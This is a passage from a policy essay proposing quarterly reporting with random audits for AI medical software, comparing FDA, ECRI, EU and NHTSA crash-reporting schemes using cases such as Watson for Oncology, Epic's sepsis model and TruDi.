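| Who measured | Two hospital pharmacists with no tie to the seller, who chose a treatment before seeing the software's; the hospital paid |

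The claim comes from the claim sheet and must define what counts as an error. For software that makes predictions, it must also set the point after which a prediction no longer counts. Counting late scores made Epic's sepsis model look far better than it was, and a quarterly report that did the same would have confirmed Epic's figures.

If the seller has built its product on another company's language model, the report should give the version numbers of both the product and the model and keep results from different versions separate.

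Every adverse event report Babic and colleagues studied was missing the field for setting. A report can describe the setting without naming the hospital, by giving the type of hospital, the equipment and the users. That should be enough for somebody to notice if errors cluster around one type of scanner.

The number of uses should come from the software's own logs and include failed requests. It provides the denominator for failure rates and shows whether people still want the product. If uses fell from 2,500 to 300 a quarter while the wards stayed full, doctors would have given up on it. In Babic and colleagues' triage example, physicians ignore a useless tool, and only this count would reveal that.

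The audit entry has to give both the number of errors and the number checked. With 36 errors in 600, the true error rate probably lies between 4.4% and 8.2% (a 95% confidence interval), so the advertised 2% is not credible. Six errors in 100 would also be a 6% error rate, but the interval would run from about 3% to 12%.

Overrides are only useful when the audit has sorted them into rejections of right and wrong recommendations. In the example, doctors rejected 43 of the 600 recommendations, or about 7%. If the error rate had been the advertised 2% and doctors had behaved the same way, they would have rejected 3 of 12 wrong recommendations and about 35 of 588 right ones, or about 6% overall. Tripling the error rate therefore raises the override rate by only about one percentage point. The most important figure for patients is the 27 wrong recommendations that doctors followed, which suggests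 about 110 among the quarter's 2,500.

Subgroups should be listed before anyone sees the results, because a search through enough groups will almost always find one that looks bad by chance. Kidney function is an obvious choice for an antibiotic advisor, since it affects the dose. The report should give counts as well as percentages for each group. A small hospital may audit only 10 patients with poor kidney function in a quarter, which is too few to show much, but 20 such hospitals can combine their counts into a sample of 200.

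The last field records who chose the sample, who judged the answers, who paid, and whether the judges had already seen the software's recommendation. Readers need to know when the seller paid for a result, though the result can still be useful. IBM sponsored the Bumrungrad study, for example, and its counts were unfavorable to Watson.

### What should set off a report

Harm, a malfunction or a measured result below the claim can each trigger a report. Harm is the easiest trigger to defend because everyone agrees that regulators should know about deaths. But it is also the latest trigger, and when patients are very ill, people can argue indefinitely about the cause. A malfunction trigger catches crashes and missing output but works badly for wrong answers, as it does in the FDA's reports.

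A result below the claim is the only trigger that catches a general loss of accuracy, and someone has to measure accuracy for it to work. If the advertised error rate is 2%, reviewers should find about 12 errors in the quarterly audit of 600 outputs. If 20 or more errors raise an alarm, a product that meets its claim will set it off in about 2% of quarters. A product with a 3% error rate will set it off in only about a third of quarters, one with 4% in about 82%, and one with 6% in almost all.

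All three triggers should operate together, and the hospital or seller should file the quarterly figures even when they are good. If they had to report only bad results, a missing report could mean either that the product had passed or that nobody had checked.

If sellers face consequences when their software falls short of a claim, they may claim less or replace "at most 2% errors" with "helps doctors choose with confidence". Lower claims would do no harm, since they would bring the marketed capability closer to the validated one and buyers could compare them with rivals' claims. Vague claims are a more serious problem. One remedy is a default claim that applies when the seller makes no specific one, such as that the software makes no more errors than the clinicians it advises. Sellers could also steer the audit towards easy cases, so the hospital should draw the sample from the full log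 and list every case it excluded.

### Who reports, and how soon

Hospitals have the patient records needed to check an AI advisor's answers but few staff to do it, while vendors have the staff and the legal duty but also a reason to prefer favorable results. In a December 2025 letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) argued that vendors must be accountable for the continuing integrity of their products, partly because hospitals cannot see inside "black box" systems. It added that many rural and safety net hospitals lack the staff for monitoring and so have not adopted AI at all. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products keep working, but that in her experience this is "not always happening".

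Dividing the work between the seller and the hospitals seems better than giving it all to either one. The seller would file the report and pay for the audit, and hospitals would check the outputs. A neutral body would choose those hospitals at random from the customer list, so that the seller could not pick its most enthusiastic customers.

Hospitals' strongest objection is the staff time an audit takes, and pooling the work removes most of it. Reviewing 200 charts a month takes one hospital about 33 hours. If 20 hospitals share the charts, each reviews 10 in less than two hours. A pooled audit would show whether the product meets its claim in general, but it would be slow to find a fault at a single hospital, since each would contribute only 30 charts a quarter.

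The cost of an audit also doesn't grow with sales, because the sample size depends on the error rate, not the number of uses. At $150 an hour, 400 hours of review a year cost $60,000, which is $6 a use for a product with 10,000 uses a year and 6 cents for one with a million. The objection is therefore reasonable for small products, and a regulator could let low-risk ones, such as vaccine reminders, report once a year. The AHA similarly wants requirements that rise with risk.

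Babic and colleagues suggest a quarterly update because the FDA refreshed MAUDE every three months. The FDA's new database should remove that reason, but quarterly reporting also has a statistical advantage. One pooled check of 600 outputs catches a doubled error rate about as often as three separate monthly checks of 200, with a third as many false alarms. The quarterly deadline only governs when others learn of a problem, so the hospital can pause the software after any bad month. An error that could kill should still go to the regulator within five working days.

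Liability worries both hospitals and sellers. A hospital that reports 27 wrong prescriptions may fear a lawsuit, but quarterly counts don't identify patients, and a federal law of 2005 already keeps much of what hospitals send to registered patient safety organisations out of court. Sellers would get less protection, because lawyers could use a published error rate against them. That is hard to avoid if buyers are to see the figures. A seller that reported a fault promptly and warned its customers would still be in a better position than one with unpublished slides like Andrew Norden's.

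### Publication and penalties

The results should be public, by product and version. If only the regulator sees them, the next hospital to buy the product still has to rely on the salesperson's claims. Error counts don't help a competitor copy the software, though sellers may object that publishing them exposes trade secrets. The testing doesn't have to expose trade secrets either. Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, proposes periodic revalidation in which hospitals never see the program's code and manufacturers never see patient data. Its proposal also keeps the manufacturer's acceptance criteria confidential, which buyers should resist because they couldn't tell whether the test was easy.

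Published figures can also mislead. A product that cancer centres use on difficult cases may look worse than one that small clinics use on simple cases. The setting and subgroup fields would allow a fairer comparison, though not a perfect one. Keeping the figures private would leave buyers with only the seller's comparison, which is usually more misleading.

Penalties should apply to missing, late or false reports, not to bad results. A seller fined for every error would have a reason to audit less thoroughly. A fine has to be large enough to matter to a big company, and a more direct sanction may work better. For example, a seller that misses two quarterly reports could lose the right to advertise its accuracy figure until it files them. This would extend the FTC's existing principle that a company needs evidence before it makes a claim.

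### What Babic and colleagues propose

Babic and colleagues propose quarterly updates in which manufacturers would flag significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, such as moving a triage tool from general wards to intensive care. Manufacturers would also check whether the software treats similar patients alike, by comparing pairs of patients and searching for inputs that fool it. The FDA would issue draft guidance on the measures and ask industry for comments.

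The updates would cover the changes behind many failures, and comparing similar patients would catch faults that no single case reveals. But flagging a change in conditions doesn't measure how well a product performs. A product that was never as good as its advertising, and whose training data and users stayed the same, would have no change to flag. Babic and colleagues also concede that the patient population can shift without the manufacturer knowing. They call for a performance update that includes results by demographic and socioeconomic group, but they don't specify a random audit or a count of uses. The update would need both to work, and they themselves criticize MAUDE for lacking a denominator.

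They also suggest independently investigating serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would have prevented the misclassification of two deaths among users of the Dario monitor, but it would also delay reports, so it is better to file first and correct later. They also discuss labels like those on food, which would list the populations used in training and testing. A hospital in California could learn from such a label that researchers had tested the software only on men in New York, but not that the software had since got worse.

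### The FDA's two requests for ideas

In September 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices in real use. Its questions covered most of the choices above, including which measures people use, how they balance expert review with automatic monitoring, what should trigger a closer look, and how they define and respond to "performance degradation". The agency also asked about barriers and incentives. It stated that it was not proposing any policy.

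More than 100 comments arrived before the 1 December deadline. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes the companies' argument that the FDA's quality system regulation, which governs how manufacturers design and check their products, already gives the agency what it needs. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, had already reported in January that AdvaMed, the main device lobby, considered the FDA's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology did not.

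A quality system can require a manufacturer to monitor its product, as the companies say, but the results stay in the manufacturer's files unless they lead to a reportable event or a recall. Existing controls may therefore improve a conscientious company's product without giving buyers any information.

The AHA made the most concrete proposals. It wanted new fields in MAUDE for algorithmic stability and for differences between the training data and the patients on whom hospitals use the software. It also asked for vendor standards that include performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. These proposals are close to the template above. But the AHA also asked the FDA to confirm that the standards would not apply to exempt decision support, arguing that hospitals often need such tools quickly and for a short time. That exemption is reasonable for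 a tool that a hospital builds to use for six months, but it would also cover a commercial cancer advisor sold to hundreds of hospitals.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI goes further. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency describes three possible kinds of monitoring after sale:

- repeating the tests done before sale, with the same pass marks;
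- having clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs;
- watching for drift in the patients, the data or the underlying model.

Rerunning a fixed set of test cases would catch a bad model update but not a problem with new kinds of patients. Drift monitoring can show that conditions have changed without showing whether answers got worse. Only the clinicians' review could fill in the audit field of the template, and only if the sample were random and included cases in which the software had raised no alert. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the supervising. AI judges are poor at detecting omissions, so clinicians would need to check the agents' work.

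The paper's most disputed idea is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues strongly for this. The firm notes that a study before sale tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use. Innolitics helps companies through FDA review, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right about how limited a single study's coverage is.

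The proposal's weakest point is the claim that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA would be giving up evidence in exchange for monitoring that those manufacturers would have done without the trade. It would gain only if it could make the others monitor too, and it may not have that power. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the ideas fit the agency's current legal authority. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the monitoring ideas may need new powers, while the suggestions for review before sale seem to fit existing processes. She adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

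The safety of accepting more uncertainty before sale depends on how fast monitoring works afterwards. Suppose a study before sale would have revealed the 6% error rate in the antibiotic example, and the company would have fixed it. If the FDA lets the product go on sale without that study, every 2,500 uses bring about 100 extra errors. A quarterly audit would limit the harm to roughly 100 extra errors, plus any that occurred while people decided what to do. If the FDA relied on volunteered reports, there would be about 400 extra errors for every 10,000 uses, year after year. The agency should therefore accept more uncertainty only if the authorisation lapses when monitoring results stop arriving.

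The FDA is already trying a small version of this. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data without first obtaining the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Outside the pilot, the government says the FDA has not yet authorised any device with generative AI, but Innolitics counts one, a narrow, supervised product from UpDoc that the agency cleared in December 2025. The two may be using different definitions. Either way, the paper's proposal would not change reporting for the more than 1,500 AI devices already authorised.

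The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they gave conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, because sharp categories would tempt companies to design around the boundaries. It also wants tests of specific tasks that show where a system is reliable and where it isn't, instead of a general judgement of "competency". Such tests would make claims easier to check. The health care providers in Vaidya's report want developers to bear responsibility. The FDA asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

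The FDA is unlikely to issue a rule soon. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects formal policy to take several months or years, and notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

### ECRI's contract and network

ECRI, the safety nonprofit, may produce something sooner. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said on 18 November 2026 that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way of measuring AI devices over time in the hospitals that use them. Health Data Management reports that he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. He also said that ECRI's network for reporting problems with medical devices now covered AI and had received its first AI reports.

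The reporting network depends on volunteers, so the 10,000-use calculation applies to it too. It could still be useful for faults that a single case reveals, such as an alert that went to the wrong ward, and hospitals can use it to report malfunctions they aren't required to report to the FDA. The contract matters more for underperformance. If the participating hospitals agree on one definition of an error, count every use and audit at random, ECRI could publish the first comparable error rates for AI devices in the United States. If they only share their experiences, ECRI will have another database that, like MAUDE, can't be used to calculate error rates.

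Schabacker also questioned how much human review protects patients, since a hospital that requires a clinician to look at each X-ray still doesn't know how often the clinician catches a serious mistake. The template's overrides field provides that information by counting the wrong recommendations users rejected and those they followed.

### Crash reports for automated cars

The United States has a mandatory scheme for reporting car crashes that avoids some of these problems. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes in which automated driving or advanced driver assistance had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, until NHTSA extended the limit to five days in 2025. NHTSA publishes the reports with some details removed.

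The best feature of the crash-reporting rule is that the company doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault. If the system was on and the crash was serious enough, the company must report it, whereas a device maker may reasonably conclude that its product played no part and not file a report. A similar rule for surgical navigation could require a report whenever a patient had a serious injury to an artery, the brain or the skull during an operation that used the system.

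The road scheme penalizes bad reporting. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million for the omission.

NHTSA's crash-reporting scheme shares MAUDE's main weakness, the lack of a denominator, because companies do not have to report miles driven. In the first summary, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance, but that did not show that its system was the most dangerous. Tesla had many cars on the road with the system available, and those cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers learned of crashes only when customers complained. Regulators can require mileage data, as California did when it made companies testing self-driving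 cars report theirs annually.

A reporting rule triggered by crashes cannot be applied directly to medicine, because a wrong recommendation does not produce an event as visible as a crash. For most AI advisors, random audits have to find the failures instead.

### European duties

European law comes closer to requiring a denominator. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above its lowest risk class, so it would probably cover a new product like Watson for Oncology. Manufacturers must report a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health within 10 days, and other serious incidents within 15. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This last requirement depends on a trend rather than a single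 patient, but someone still has to notice the incidents.

Makers of these products must also write periodic safety reports, every year for the higher-risk classes and at least every two years for the class below them. The reports must include sales, an estimate of the population using the device and, where practicable, how often people use it. These figures are most of what an investigator would need to interpret the rise in TruDi reports. But the periodic reports generally go to regulators and certification bodies, not the public, and the law does not require a random audit.

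In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to lighten several of these duties. The EU's AI Act will separately require makers of high-risk AI to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. These requirements were due to apply to AI in medical devices in August 2027, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to a year. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the United States all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. He thinks patients could benefit, but only if somebody enforces and pays for the monitoring.

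### Three cases under each design

Of these designs, only the FDA's adverse event system was operating when hospitals used the three products below, and it may not have covered all of them. The verdicts are therefore inferences from the public record. They assume that each design applied to each product and that companies complied.

| Design | Watson for Oncology | Epic's first sepsis model | TruDi after AI |
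|---|---|---|---|
| FDA adverse event reports | Probably never. A poor choice of treatment is hard to tell from the course of the cancer. | Probably never. Doctors expect some sepsis to escape any alarm. | A weak alarm within a year or two of the 2021 update, from the number of reports. Nobody could tell more failures from more operations. |
| Volunteered network like ECRI's | Perhaps by 2017, if hospitals such as the Danish one had sent in their figures. | Only after a hospital had done its own study, so no earlier than Michigan's. | About the same as adverse event reports, or slightly earlier if staff had reported near misses. |
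| Babic and colleagues' quarterly updates | Only if IBM had measured Watson against something other than its trainers' choices. | Within a quarter or two, if Epic had tested the model at customers' hospitals and counted only early warnings. | A flag for the new software in the first quarter, but no verdict on it without failures per operation. |
| The FDA's 2026 monitoring ideas | Never from repeating the original tests, since the trainers had set the answers. Within months from a review by independent oncologists. | Within months, if clinicians had also reviewed patients without alerts. | At the update, if the repeated tests had measured the position of instruments during realistic operations. |
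| Current European duties | Perhaps in the first yearly or two-yearly report, through hospitals' complaints. | Probably never, because few users would have recognised a missed warning as an incident. | Within one or two years, if the company had compared incidents with sales or use. |
| Automatic reports, as for car crashes | Never. A bad recommendation has no visible event to trigger a report. | Never, unless every case of sepsis counted as an event, which would amount to an audit. | In the first year, from every serious injury during an operation that used the system. The cause would still need a count of operations. |
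| Quarterly report with a random audit and a trigger below the claim | In the first few quarters, possibly by 2015, if IBM had stated a testable figure and oncologists outside its training hospital had judged the answers. | In the first quarter at a large hospital, if the claim had fixed when a warning counted. | Within two or three quarters, from failures per operation before and after the update. Reviewers could not have checked the position of instruments from charts alone. |
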